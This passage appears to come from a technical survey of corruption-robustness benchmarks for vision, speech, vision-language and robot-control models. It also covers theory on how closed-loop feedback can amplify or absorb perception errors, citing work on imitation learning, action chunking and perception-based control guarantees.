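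The evidence from real weather is more limited. Michaelis and colleagues trained detectors on clear-weather driving images and found almost no loss on images labelled "rainy" (an AP of 27.6, against 27.8 in clear weather), but many of those images showed only wet roads. Snow lowered the AP to 23.6. A detector trained on daytime images scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night, and adding repainted images to its training data raised the night score by one point. The same method gained 7.5 points in the thickest fog of Foggy Cityscapes, but that fog is also synthetic, though simulated more carefully than ImageNet-C's. The results support their conclusion that robustness to synthetic corruptions is connected to robustness to natural ones, but the gains on real images are small.

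ImageNet-C's original code was written for images of a fixed size. Michaelis and colleagues rewrote it for images of any dimensions and released it as a library called imagecorruptions, which may be the most reusable part of their work. A program can call the library on each image as it arrives, as closed-loop tests such as RobustNav require.

### Driving: lost frames, misaligned sensors and missing lidar points

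Many self-driving cars carry lidar, a scanner that sends out laser pulses and measures how long the echoes take to return. This produces a point cloud, a set of 3D points where the pulses hit something. A 3D detector uses point clouds, camera images or both to estimate the position, size and orientation of other road users.

Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, designed 27 corruptions for these sensors, each at five severity levels. They applied them to three driving datasets, KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo, and named the results KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. Four corruptions are kinds of weather and three add noise to camera images, much as in ImageNet-C. Most of the others have no counterpart in a photograph:

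- **Missing points.** A puddle may return no echo, so one corruption deletes the points in a randomly chosen area. Others thin out the whole cloud or cut off part of the field of view.
- **Errors about the car's own movement.** A lidar scan takes time, and the car moves while it runs. Software corrects for this with an estimate of the car's position, and the corruption adds small errors to that estimate.
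- **Sensors that point in slightly different directions.** Bumps can shift a camera relative to the lidar. Dong and colleagues simulate this by adding noise to the stored calibration. An error of one degree moves a point 30 metres away by about half a metre, roughly the width of a pedestrian.
- **Sensors that are out of step.** One sensor delivers its previous reading while the other is up to date. At 50 kilometres per hour, a delay of a tenth of a second puts the car 1.4 metres from where the old reading was taken.

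KITTI-C has only 24 of the 27 corruptions, because KITTI's data cover only the area in front of the car and lack the timestamps and position records that some corruptions need. Which corruptions apply also depends on the detector's sensors. Camera noise, for example, doesn't affect a detector that uses only lidar. Dong and colleagues therefore warn that their average score, the mean AP over all applicable corruptions and severity levels, is not directly comparable between lidar, camera and combined models.

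Motion-related corruptions did the most damage across the 24 detectors tested. Camera-only detectors were extremely vulnerable to image corruptions, and detectors that combined lidar with cameras held up better. Among the combined models, however, those that were more robust to corrupted images tended to be less robust to corrupted point clouds. Data augmentation brought only small gains, although it had helped image classifiers a lot.

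*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) presents RoboBEV, a benchmark for models that merge the images from a car's six cameras into one overhead view. It has eight corruptions at three severity levels, and six of them change the image, such as darkness, snow and motion blur. The other two remove images. "Camera Crash" removes two, four or five of the cameras, and "Frame Lost" drops frames at random with a probability of 2/6, 4/6 or 5/6. The two remove the same share of the images on average, but all 22 detectors in the published results kept less of their score under Frame Lost than under Camera Crash, so the effect evidently depends on more than the amount of missing data.

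RoboBEV uses the nuScenes detection score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines AP with errors in position, size, direction, speed and other attributes. Xie and colleagues compute an mCE from it by treating one minus the score as the error and using the detector DETR3D as the baseline. They also report a resilience rate, the share of the clean score that remains under corruption. DETR3D scores 0.422 on clean images and keeps 71% of that under corruption. Sparse4D, a later detector, scores 0.544 and keeps 55%. Multiplying each clean score by its resilience rate gives an average of 0.299 under corruption for both detectors, so Sparse4D loses the whole advantage it had on clean images.

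Memory of earlier frames can make a detector more robust. SOLOFusion, which combines recent frames with a longer history, had the best mCE, at 92.9. It kept 71% of its score under Camera Crash, compared with 65% for versions that used only the short or only the long history. But some other detectors with memory did no better than those without it. In one of them, BEVFormer, errors in the internal features grew over consecutive corrupted frames, although they stayed smaller than without the memory. The recording fixed the car's route, so these errors could build up only inside the model.

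A second sensor does not always compensate when the first one fails. BEVFusion, which uses both cameras and lidar, scored 0.714 with both working and 0.680 with the cameras blacked out. When Xie and colleagues deleted all lidar points outside a 90-degree wedge in front of the car, the score fell to 0.334, although all six cameras still worked. A version trained on cameras alone scored higher, at 0.412. The fusion model had apparently come to rely on the lidar during training and made little use of the images. Dark images could also do harm. With intact lidar and darkened images, BEVFusion scored 0.679, compared with 0.693 for a lidar-only version.

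Xie and colleagues also tried training on the corruptions, but warned that this defeats the benchmark's purpose of comparing models. BEVFormer's score in snow rose from 0.186 to 0.381, but under Camera Crash it rose only from 0.315 to 0.327, because training can't restore the missing camera images. In a separate test on real night-time images, a detector trained only on daytime images scored 0.085. Training with synthetic corruptions raised this to 0.125, still less than a third of its daytime score.

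The same corruptions also hurt segmentation. CVT, a model that marks the areas vehicles occupy on an overhead map, is scored by the overlap between the marked and true areas. Its score fell from 0.348 on clean images to 0.177 in snow and 0.170 under Frame Lost.

Other groups have studied lidar alone. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022) argues that two earlier point-cloud benchmarks, with 7 and 15 corruptions, were too limited for driving. According to *MultiCorrupt* (2024), Robo3D tests lidar-only models for detection and segmentation. *MultiCorrupt* applies corruptions to lidar and cameras together, which matters in bad weather because real fog affects both sensors. Xie and colleagues left fog and snow out of their tests of combined models because pairing foggy images with a clear point cloud would be unrealistic.

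Xie and colleagues also call their dataset nuScenes-C, so two benchmarks share the name. Dong and colleagues' version has 27 corruptions at five levels. Its main scores are plain AP and the nuScenes detection score over ten object types, according to the review *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024). Anyone comparing published nuScenes-C results should first check which dataset each one used.

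### Speech: a severity scale with a physical unit

Speech Robust Bench brings the approach to speech recognition, where the input is a recording and the output is a string of words. The usual score is the word error rate:

$$\mathrm{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of words the speaker said, and $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words the system replaced, left out and added. If someone says "put the cup down" and the system writes "put a cup down now", it has replaced one word and added one, so the rate is 2/4, or 50%. Unlike a classifier's error rate, this rate can exceed 100% if the system adds many words.

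Speech researchers usually grade noise by the signal-to-noise ratio, measured in decibels. At 10 decibels the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at 0 decibels they are equal. This gives different noises a common unit, which ImageNet-C's blur and fog lack. But noises of equal power aren't necessarily equally difficult, because a second voice can be more confusing than a steady hum. The word error rate also counts all words equally, although for a robot that takes spoken orders, missing "the" is harmless and missing "don't" could be serious.

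### Vision-language models: is the model using the image at all?

A vision-language model (VLM) answers written questions about images. VLAs are built on VLMs, so weaknesses in VLMs could carry over to robots. But a VLM can sometimes guess the answer from the question alone, in which case corrupting the image has no effect.

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, measured this directly. They define visual gain as a model's accuracy with clean images minus its accuracy with no image. They then divide the accuracy lost under a corruption by the visual gain:

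$$\mathrm{RCE}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{no image}}}\times 100\%$$

At 100%, the corrupted image is no more useful than no image. Above that, the model would do better without it.

They tested 11 open-weight models on samples from two multiple-choice benchmarks. MMBench mostly tests perception, and MMMU-Pro contains university-level problems that need more reasoning. Across nine models in the main comparison, the visual gain averaged 46.7 points on MMBench and only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Small losses on MMMU-Pro may therefore show only that the images mattered little.

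A small visual gain also makes the RCE unstable. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B gained 7.1 points from the images, and its largest loss under corruption was 7.4 points, which gives an RCE of 104%. Its average RCE of −6.8% means that accuracy rose under corruption by half a percentage point, or about three of the 532 questions.

The benchmark has 49 distortions, 42 with three severity levels and seven that are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. Besides the usual noise, blur and weather, they include rotation, partly covered images, watermarks, resolution changes and mirroring. Resizing and warping caused the largest losses, up to 34 points on MMBench. Glass blur lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points even at its lowest severity, while the strongest reduction in brightness lowered them by 1.6. Saxena and colleagues conclude that these models are good at meaning but fragile to spatial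 changes. They suggest, but did not test, that warping disrupts the small patches into which the models divide an image. If this explanation is right, it matters for robots, because an arm needs exact positions and the software between camera and policy often resizes images.

A corruption should leave the correct answer unchanged, but some of the 49 changes can alter it. A horizontal flip turns left into right, and inverting the colours turns a white cup black, so the original answer to a question about position or colour may be wrong. Turning the image upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points and inverting the colours lowered them by 10.1, but part of such losses could come from questions whose answers had changed.

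Glass blur was often most harmful at its lowest severity level. Saxena and colleagues take this as evidence that how severe a corruption looks is separate from how difficult it is for a model. Misordered levels may also be part of the reason, as with ImageNet-C's elastic distortion.

Saxena and colleagues also compute an mCE, using the model least accurate on clean images as the baseline. On MMBench the baseline is Gemma-3-12B, with a clean error of 14.7%, and the best model is Qwen3-VL-30B, with 9.3%. The ratio of these clean errors is 63%, and the published mCE is 62.9, so the corruption score adds almost nothing to the clean scores here. This is because most of the 133 settings do little damage. Qwen3-VL-30B loses less than two points on average, but 29.4 points in the worst setting. Because an average can hide such failures, Saxena and colleagues also report the worst loss and the share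 of settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy.

### Questions about robot scenes, without action

Two benchmarks from 2026 use images that a robot might see. In *RoboStressBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that ImageNet-C's noise, pixelation and computed blur only partly reflect the problems in such scenes. They collected about 7,200 examples of 16 difficulties in four groups: materials (such as glass or shiny metal), viewpoint, lighting, and geometry (such as clutter or objects in a stack). The images came from existing datasets, new photographs, web searches, and an image editor that added the difficulty to an ordinary picture. The models answer multiple-choice questions, point to a place or draw a box around an object.

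The best of 16 models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored 58.1% overall, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 46.2% and Gemini 3.1 with 44.8%. The best model scored 69.1% when something partly hid the object but only 27.1% on stacked objects. It scored 92.9% on planning questions and 42.5% on locating a target. This gap matters for a robot arm because a correct plan won't help if the gripper goes to the wrong place.

The difficult conditions do not account for all of the missing 42 points. The photographs of real clutter have no uncluttered copy for comparison, and the scoring for boxes requires an overlap of 0.95, which is hard to reach even on a clear image. The edited pictures give a fairer measure because the models answer the same question about each picture before and after editing. On these pairs, the Qwen3.6 models fell from 64.3% to 40.1%. The InternVL3.5 models fell from 10.0% to 9.9%, but only because their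 score was already so low before editing.

Wu and colleagues also used a program to identify the difficulty in an image and an image editor to try to remove it, then gave the model both the original and the edited version. This raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B from 43.2% to 49.0%. An editor that brightens a dark corner can also add details that were not there, so a robot would need some check that the edited image still shows the real scene.

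All of RoboStressBench is open-loop. A model can't move the camera to see behind a box, as a robot could, and pointing to the wrong cup has no physical consequences, such as knocking something over.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Image Quality Assessment for Embodied AI*, came closer to robot action with a dataset called Embodied-IQA. They applied 30 distortions to each of 1,230 images of robot tasks, choosing one of five levels at random each time, which gave 36,900 distorted images. They set the levels so that different distortions at the same level looked equally bad to people. Fifteen VLMs then described what to do in each of five tasks per image, and 15 VLAs produced a movement for a robot arm.

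The scores measure how similar a model's output on a distorted image is to its output on the clean one. For a VLA, the comparison covers the arm's change of position, its rotation and whether the gripper opens or closes. This resembles ImageNet-P's test of stability more than ImageNet-C's test of accuracy, because a model that makes the same bad movement on both images gets the top score. When the outputs are text, two instructions can score as similar even when they would send a robot to different places. In one example, the clean image led to "Move toward the green board" and a distorted one to "Move toward the black board", which scored 4.2 out of 5.

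The images that scored badly varied widely between models. The rank correlation between two models' scores averaged about 0.3 for VLMs and 0.25 for VLAs, so a distortion's effect on one policy only weakly predicts its effect on another. Scores were also much lower for first-person images, such as those from a camera on the robot's wrist, than for third-person images.

The VLM and VLA scores are open-loop, since each output depends on a single stored image. Li and colleagues also ran 1,500 trials on a real arm, with five VLAs, ten simple tasks and all 30 distortions. A success scored 100, a miss lost one point for each centimetre between the arm's final position and its position after the clean image, and a collision with the table or wall scored 0. The average trial scores for each distortion had a rank correlation of 0.448 with the open-loop VLM scores and 0.671 with the open-loop VLA scores.

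Comparing actions thus seems to predict the arm's performance better than comparing descriptions. But with only 30 distortions, the true correlations could plausibly lie between about 0.1 and 0.7 for the VLMs and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the VLAs. The trials show what happens when a real arm carries out a decision based on a distorted image. They close the loop only if the arm takes new images as it moves and uses them to correct itself, rather than following a sequence of steps planned from one distorted image.

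### Does an unweighted average mean anything?

These benchmarks average over very different lists, and their severity levels follow different rules.

| Benchmark and task | Corruptions | Severity rule | Score | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michaelis and colleagues: object detection | 15 from ImageNet-C | Five levels with fixed settings | Mean AP (mPC) and share of clean AP kept | Faster R-CNN keeps 33% to 60% of its clean score |
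| Dong and colleagues: 3D detection | 27 for lidar and cameras | Five levels | Mean AP and share lost | Motion-related corruptions do the most damage |
| Xie and colleagues: overhead view from car cameras | 8, including lost cameras and frames | Three levels, limited so that models don't fail completely | mCE relative to DETR3D, and share of clean score kept | Better clean scores don't guarantee a larger share kept |
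| Saxena and colleagues: questions about images | 49, including flips and resizing | Three levels for 42, on or off for 7 | Accuracy lost, RCE and mCE | Mild warping can do more harm than strong darkening |
| Wu and colleagues: questions about robot scenes | 16 physical difficulties | No graded levels | Accuracy | The best model scores 58.1% |
| Li and colleagues: instructions and arm movements | 30 | Five levels that look equally bad to people | Similarity to the output on the clean image | Models disagree about which images are bad |

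One criticism is that such an average is meaningless unless its weights match how often each corruption occurs. ImageNet-C's mCE weights its corruptions equally, but no robot works where they are all equally common.

In RoboBEV's results, the weight given to each corruption can change which model scores better. SOLOFusion has the best mCE, at 92.9 against DETR3D's 100, but it does worse than DETR3D in the dark (102.2) and in snow (106.6). Suppose darkness and snow each make up 40% of the bad conditions in a northern city in winter, and the other six corruptions share the remaining 20% equally. SOLOFusion's weighted score is then about 101, slightly worse than DETR3D's.

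But some comparisons don't depend on how the corruptions are weighted. SOLOFusion has a lower error than BEVDepth, another camera-based detector, on all eight corruptions, so it comes out ahead under any mix of them, as long as the three severity levels count equally. The criticism is right that the average doesn't estimate performance in use, but a ranking can still be sound if one model does better on every corruption in the benchmark.

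The main argument for a fixed list is that it stops researchers from reporting only the corruptions on which their method does well. KITTI-C has 24 corruptions, which gives 2,024 possible sets of three, and a method with no real advantage would probably look good on some of them. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) reports results for rain, fog and strong sunlight only, as the corruptions most relevant to driving. That choice is sensible for a method designed to deal with weather, but readers can't compare its average with results over the full list, such as those that *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) gives for 27 corruptions.

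This argument justifies fixing the list of corruptions, but it doesn't justify weighting them equally. Any fixed list also reflects its makers' choices, such as the large share of noises and blurs in ImageNet-C. If the score for every corruption and severity level is published, nobody can leave out the bad results, and readers can weight the scores to match their own cameras. For example, a warehouse operator could count the dark, blurred and missing frames in a month of recordings and use those counts to recalculate the average.

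For a robot, even those counts would depend on its policy. Turning faster causes more motion blur, and staying farther from objects makes them smaller in the image. Weights based on one policy's recordings could therefore be wrong for another policy, even with the same robot in the same warehouse.

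## Theory: how feedback can enlarge or absorb visual errors

Feedback between a robot's actions and its camera images can turn a small visual error into a failed task or remove the error within a few steps. Results from imitation learning and control theory explain what determines the outcome.

### An average that depends on the policy

In the closed loop described earlier, the camera $g$, the corruption $c$, the policy $\pi$ and the physics $T$ together determine the next state, $s_{t+1}=T\big(s_t,\pi(c(g(s_t)))\big)$. Let $d_{\pi,c}$ be the distribution of the states the robot passes through, averaged over an episode of $H$ steps, and let $d_*$ be the same average for a human demonstrator. Let $\ell(s)$ be 1 if the policy, given the corrupted image of state $s$, chooses a different action from the demonstrator, and 0 otherwise. This gives two error rates:

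$$\varepsilon_{\text{open}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_*}[\ell(s)],\qquad \varepsilon_{\text{closed}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi,c}}[\ell(s)]$$

A test on recorded images estimates the first. More recordings make that estimate more precise, but the robot's performance depends on the second.

Suppose policy A errs on 1% of blurred images from the demonstrator's usual path and policy B errs on 2%. Both err on 30% of images from anywhere else, because they had no training examples there. If A tends to drift and spends 20% of its time off the path, its closed-loop error rate is $0.8\times1\%+0.2\times30\%$, or 6.8%. If B corrects itself quickly and spends only 2% of its time off the path, its rate is about 2.6%. B therefore makes fewer mistakes on the robot, even though A does better on recorded images from the usual path.

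ImageNet-C is one step further from the robot, because a wrong label need not lead to a wrong action.

### A 1% error rate over 300 steps

Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of error at each step of a 300-step task, independent of the other steps. If any error makes the task fail, the robot succeeds with probability $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%.

If the robot can instead correct each error in five steps, it makes about three errors and finishes roughly 15 steps late. With a generous time limit, it nearly always succeeds. If one error in ten is fatal and the rest are recoverable, the success rate is $0.999^{300}$, or 74%.

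Success also depends on how the errors are spread across episodes. Suppose 1% of images still cause fatal errors, but they all come from the 1% of episodes in which something covers the lens completely. The robot then succeeds in 99% of episodes, compared with 5% in the first case, even though the error rate per image is the same.

Some errors make further errors more likely without ending the attempt. *Robots That Take Initiative* models this by adding a fixed amount to the error rate after every error. If the rate starts at 1% per step and each error adds one percentage point, the expected number of errors over 300 steps is about 19, compared with three if the rate stayed at 1%.

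### How fast errors can accumulate

In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy a demonstrator's actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost of an imperfect copy can grow with the square of the task's length. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy errs at a rate $\varepsilon$ in the demonstrator's states, the total cost $J$ satisfies

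$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+H^2\varepsilon$$

where $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator. One factor of $H$ comes from the $H$ opportunities to make a first mistake. The other comes from the steps that remain after it, when the policy may be in unfamiliar states and do everything wrong. With 300 steps and one error in 10,000, the bound allows an extra cost of 9, whereas mistakes with no after-effects would cost only 0.03. At an error rate of 1% the bound is 900, which is more than the highest possible cost of 300 and therefore gives no information.

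Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which errors accumulate. A program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In training it gets the correct previous item, but in use it gets its own previous answer. With only two possible items, one mistake can make every later answer wrong until a second mistake reverses it. For an error rate of 1% in training, their formula implies about 126 mistakes over 300 steps, compared with three if each mistake affected only one step.

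Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), trains the policy on states that it reaches itself. The developer trains a first policy on demonstrations, runs it, asks the expert for the right action in each state it visited, adds those answers to the training data and retrains. After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies has a low error rate in its own states. If that rate is $\varepsilon$, the bound becomes

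$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uH\varepsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the cost grows in proportion to $H$. When a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $H$ and the square returns. DAgger also can't restore information that a corruption has removed. If a smear hides the doll completely, the policy will keep making errors however many answers the expert provides.

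Asking an expert about every new state takes a lot of the expert's time, so some developers create the missing examples artificially. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the driving policy ChauffeurNet was trained on artificially disturbed trajectories that showed it how to recover. The paper also notes that the usual open-loop measure, the distance between the planned and recorded paths, often fails to capture how well a policy recovers from its own mistakes.

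The quadratic bound describes the worst case. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) identified an intermediate case in which the demonstrator visits every state the policy will reach, at least occasionally. If the policy visits no state more than $K$ times as often as the demonstrator does, the extra cost is at most the smaller of $HKu\varepsilon$ and $H^2\varepsilon$. With $H=300$, $K=5$ and $u=2$, the first is one-thirtieth of the second. They also found that plain copying did very well on the imitation benchmarks then common, so those benchmarks could not show how errors accumulate in harder tasks.

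### When actions are continuous

These bounds count an action as either right or wrong, which suits a choice between "turn left" and "turn right". But a robot arm's commands are real numbers, so moving 10.1 millimetres instead of 10 counts as an error. A policy's error rate can therefore be 100% even when it copies the expert closely.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) measures error by how far each action is from the demonstrator's. It constructs tasks in which the robot's error when it runs the learned policy exceeds its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows like $1.05^H$ over $H$ steps, up to a ceiling. At 100 steps, $1.05^H$ is about 130. The result is surprising because the systems are stable, meaning that disturbances die out exponentially, both when the robot does nothing and when the demonstrator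 is in control.

The demonstrations fit more than one possible set of physical laws, and the learner can't tell which is true. A policy that copies the demonstrator closely may damp errors under one set and amplify them under another. The proof applies to policies that respond smoothly to the current state, with either no random noise or noise from the same distribution in every state. It doesn't apply if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. Errors also don't grow this way if the policy and the robot together form a stable loop. If the loop shrinks every disturbance by 20% per step and the policy corrects a fifth of any displacement, the bound limits the error in use to 11 times the error on the demonstrations, however long the task is.

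Many current policies avoid the construction by predicting a chunk of several actions from one image and executing them before looking again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that if the robot's dynamics are stable, long enough chunks keep the accumulated error bounded however long the task is. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz et al., 2026) attributes much of the benefit to using older images, recorded before the policy had drifted as far. In that paper's worst case, ignoring constant factors, errors over $H$ steps can grow as $2^H$ if the policy acts on the current image, but at most as $(k+1)^{H/k}$ if it acts on images up to $k$ steps old. For $H=20$ and $k=10$, these are about a million and 121.

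On Libero-10, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, their policy succeeded in 19.8% of episodes when it chose each action from the current image. It succeeded in 88.7% when it chose actions in chunks, and in 86.8% when it chose each action separately from an older image. These tests used clean images. With corrupted images, a chunk could let the robot ignore a brief glitch or commit it to several wrong actions in a row.

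*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested whether control loops damp or amplify errors by adding a small error to one action in 12 simulated manipulation tasks and tracking the deviation over the following steps. In most states the measurement was too small or too uncertain to classify, but among the rest, growth was more common than decay. On demonstrations of the Square task, the median growth rate was 0.017 per step, which enlarges a deviation by about half over 24 steps. On Can, an easier task, the rate was 0.009, which enlarges it by about a quarter. Letting the policy choose a new action after every step rarely turned growth into clear decay. A visual error that produces a wrong action may therefore persist or grow even if the next image is clear.

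### Constant errors and independent noise

Feedback's ability to absorb sensing errors depends strongly on whether they persist. Let $x_t$ be the distance in centimetres between a gripper and its target, positive to the right and negative to the left. At each step the camera reports $x_t+e_t$, where $e_t$ is the sensing error, and the robot corrects a fifth of the distance it sees:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-0.2\,(x_t+e_t)$$

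With a constant error of 1 cm, the gripper comes to rest where the reported distance is zero, at $x=-1$, which is 1 cm from the target.

If $e_t$ is instead independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm, successive errors partly cancel. The variance $v$ of the gripper's position settles where $v=0.8^2v+0.2^2$, so $v=1/9$ and the standard deviation is 0.33 cm. An error that changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between successive steps, is an intermediate case.

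| Sensing error, typical size 1 cm | Typical final distance (cm) | Within 0.5 cm of the target | Within 2 cm of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.00 | 0% | 100% |
| Slowly changing | 0.83 | 45% | 98% |
| Independent at each step | 0.33 | 87% | Almost 100% |

A test that scores each image separately gives all three the same result, a typical error of 1 cm. Whether the difference between them matters depends on the task. Any of the three would be accurate enough for placing a doll in a wide box, but a constant 1 cm offset would prevent the robot from inserting a plug.

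A robot that corrects only 5% of the distance per step would reduce the effect of independent noise to 0.16 cm. But it would take about 45 steps instead of 10 to shorten the distance from 10 cm to 1 cm, and the constant error would still leave it 1 cm off.

Errors can also grow under the same equation if the sensing error depends on the gripper's position. If the robot sees the target on the wrong side and at half the true distance, then $e_t=-1.5x_t$ and $x_{t+1}=1.1x_t$. The distance grows by 10% per step, or tenfold in about 24 steps.

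Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, found a similar contrast in learned policies. He trained simulated arms on object positions with added random noise. The demonstrators had always steered towards the object, so the arm's own position also gave a clue to where the object was. The policies learned to combine that clue with the noisy reading, and the weight they gave the reading was close to

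$$\alpha=\frac{V}{V+s^2}$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the noise and $V$ is the variance of the error in the policy's estimate from the arm's position. On Square, with noise of 12 mm and $\sqrt V$ of about 6.5 mm, $\alpha$ is 0.23. In an open-loop test, moving the reading by 10 mm therefore changed the action only as much as moving the object by 2.3 mm would normally do.

That protection did not last in the closed loop. When the reading had a constant offset, the arm moved towards the wrong place, and its own position then seemed consistent with the error. In one set of policies for the Can task, $\alpha$ was 0.25, but the arm's final aim shifted by about 85% of the offset. All 15 policies that passed Malili's preset checks were more sensitive in the closed loop than in the open loop. His stronger prediction, that every policy would follow the offset completely, held for only eight.

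Policies with lower open-loop sensitivity also tended to succeed less often. A benchmark that rewards policies for changing their output less under corruption could therefore favour policies that succeed less often. Malili's noise affected a list of coordinates rather than an image, so the experiment tests the feedback argument but does not show which image corruptions cause constant offsets.

In driving, long gaps in detection can do more harm than frequent short ones. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) connected a driving simulator to Apollo, an open-source driving system, and deleted the vehicle ahead from Apollo's list of detected objects for varying periods. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75% and then levelled off. The length of the gaps had a much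 larger effect. If each gap was short, the car could often avoid a collision even with a low detection rate.

The result was different when a pedestrian stepped into the road. Piazzoni and colleagues left the detections intact but made Apollo repeatedly fail to link them to the same person. When the chance of this failure approached one half, Apollo couldn't estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. Frequent brief errors were harmless when Apollo followed a car that was always in the way, but dangerous when it had to predict movement from several frames.

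Some safety analyses already take time and context into account. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), a study of failure rates in automated vehicles, estimates that a false alarm on German motorways has noticeable consequences only if it lasts more than a second and causes continuous emergency braking. *The missing link* (2021) bases its safety argument on patterns of errors, such as missed vehicles within 20 metres of the car, because missing a vehicle far away may be harmless.

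### When a camera-based controller comes with a guarantee

Engineers can sometimes prove that visual errors will stay within limits. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, studied a robot that estimates its position from images with a learned program and passes the estimate to a conventional controller. Their proof combines two inequalities:

$$e\le R_0+S\,q,\qquad q\le D+G\,e$$

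Here $e$ is the largest sensing error during the run and $q$ is the largest distance from states in the training data. The first inequality holds because the program is reliable near its training data: $R_0$ is its largest error on the training images, and $S$ is how fast the error can grow with distance from them. In the second, $D$ is how far the robot would stray with perfect sensing, and $G$ is how strongly sensing errors push it off course. Together they give

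$$e\le\frac{R_0+SD}{1-SG}\qquad\text{if } SG<1$$

The robot must also stay within the distance $r$ of the training data over which $S$ is valid.

In the gripper example, $G$ is 1 because sensing errors of at most 1 cm can't hold the gripper more than 1 cm off. Let $R_0=1$ cm, $S=0.2$, $D=5$ cm and $r=10$ cm. The sensing error then stays below 2.5 cm and the robot stays within 7.5 cm of its training data, so the guarantee holds. If blur raises $R_0$ to 2 cm and $S$ to 0.5, the bounds rise to 9 cm for the sensing error and 14 cm for the distance from the training data. This distance exceeds $r$, so the guarantee no longer holds. The robot may still succeed, because the bounds describe the worst case.

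Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simple simulated vehicle with dashboard images from CARLA, a driving simulator. Sensing errors grew as the vehicle moved away from the training data. Standard controllers that did not account for this drove the vehicle into unfamiliar states, where the position estimates failed. Controllers designed to satisfy the condition kept the vehicle close to the training data.

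The guarantee requires known, linear dynamics and densely sampled training images around the planned route. These assumptions suit a car following a known road better than an arm grasping a doll, where contact changes the dynamics abruptly. The main proof also assumes that the image depends only on the robot's state, which excludes random corruption. Dean and colleagues say that many of their results extend to noise with a limited effect on the position estimate. Their examples are random pixel noise and small occlusions, which they say many vision algorithms withstand. This needs checking for each model, since an ordinary ResNet-50 mislabels most images with ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise. An mCE can't replace that check because it is an average rate of wrong labels, while the proof requires the largest position error.

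### Predictions that experiments can test

Whether feedback absorbs or enlarges a visual error depends on five main factors, and each leads to a prediction that closed-loop trials could refute.

| Factor | Prediction | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Task tolerance | A constant offset does little harm until it exceeds the tolerance, then causes almost every attempt to fail | Score the same trials with several success distances |
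| Recovery | If errors are fatal and independent, doubling the task's length squares the success rate, for example from 70% to 49%; if they are recoverable, the robot mainly takes longer | Vary the task's length |
| Persistence | Of two corruptions with equal scores on single images, the one whose sensing errors keep the same direction does more harm to position control | Compare noise that stays fixed for an episode with noise that changes in every frame |
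| Other sensors | A second sensor helps if its errors are independent of the camera's and the policy uses it | Corrupt each sensor alone, then both together |
| Memory | Averaging over frames reduces independent noise but not a constant offset | Vary the number of past frames under fixed and changing noise |

To apply the persistence test, researchers would also have to record the position errors themselves and check how long they last. A fixed pattern of noise on the image doesn't necessarily produce a fixed position error, because the scene moves behind the pattern.

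A second source of information, such as a depth sensor or a wrist camera, could reduce a constant offset. If it reports the correct position and the policy gives it half the weight, the gripper in the example stops 0.5 cm from the target instead of 1 cm. Malili's policies did not get this benefit from the arm's own position, because the mistaken policy had moved the arm there.

Memory can also introduce errors. Spencer and colleagues describe a car that learns to predict braking from its previous action, because human drivers who are braking usually continue to do so. Once the car brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. A corruption lasting a single frame could trigger the same loop.

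Researchers can also use a simulator to measure directly how much feedback contributes, because it can produce both a clean and a corrupted image of any state. Suppose a policy chooses the wrong action in 2% of the demonstrator's states with clean images and in 5% with corrupted ones. When the policy controls the robot using corrupted images, it reaches different states and errs in 14% of them. Of the 12 added percentage points, three occur without feedback and nine come from the change in states. If the policy would still err in 10% of those states with clean images, wiping the lens halfway through the task would immediately remove only four of the 12 points. To remove the other eight, the robot would have to return to familiar states.

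## Simulated navigation and driving under graded corruptions

Simulators make closed-loop testing easy because they can render a new camera view after every action. RobustNav, a 2021 benchmark set in simulated apartments, was the first systematic attempt to apply ImageNet-C's design to agents tested this way. Researchers have since added depth sensors, written instructions and road traffic.

### RobustNav's tasks, corruptions and scores

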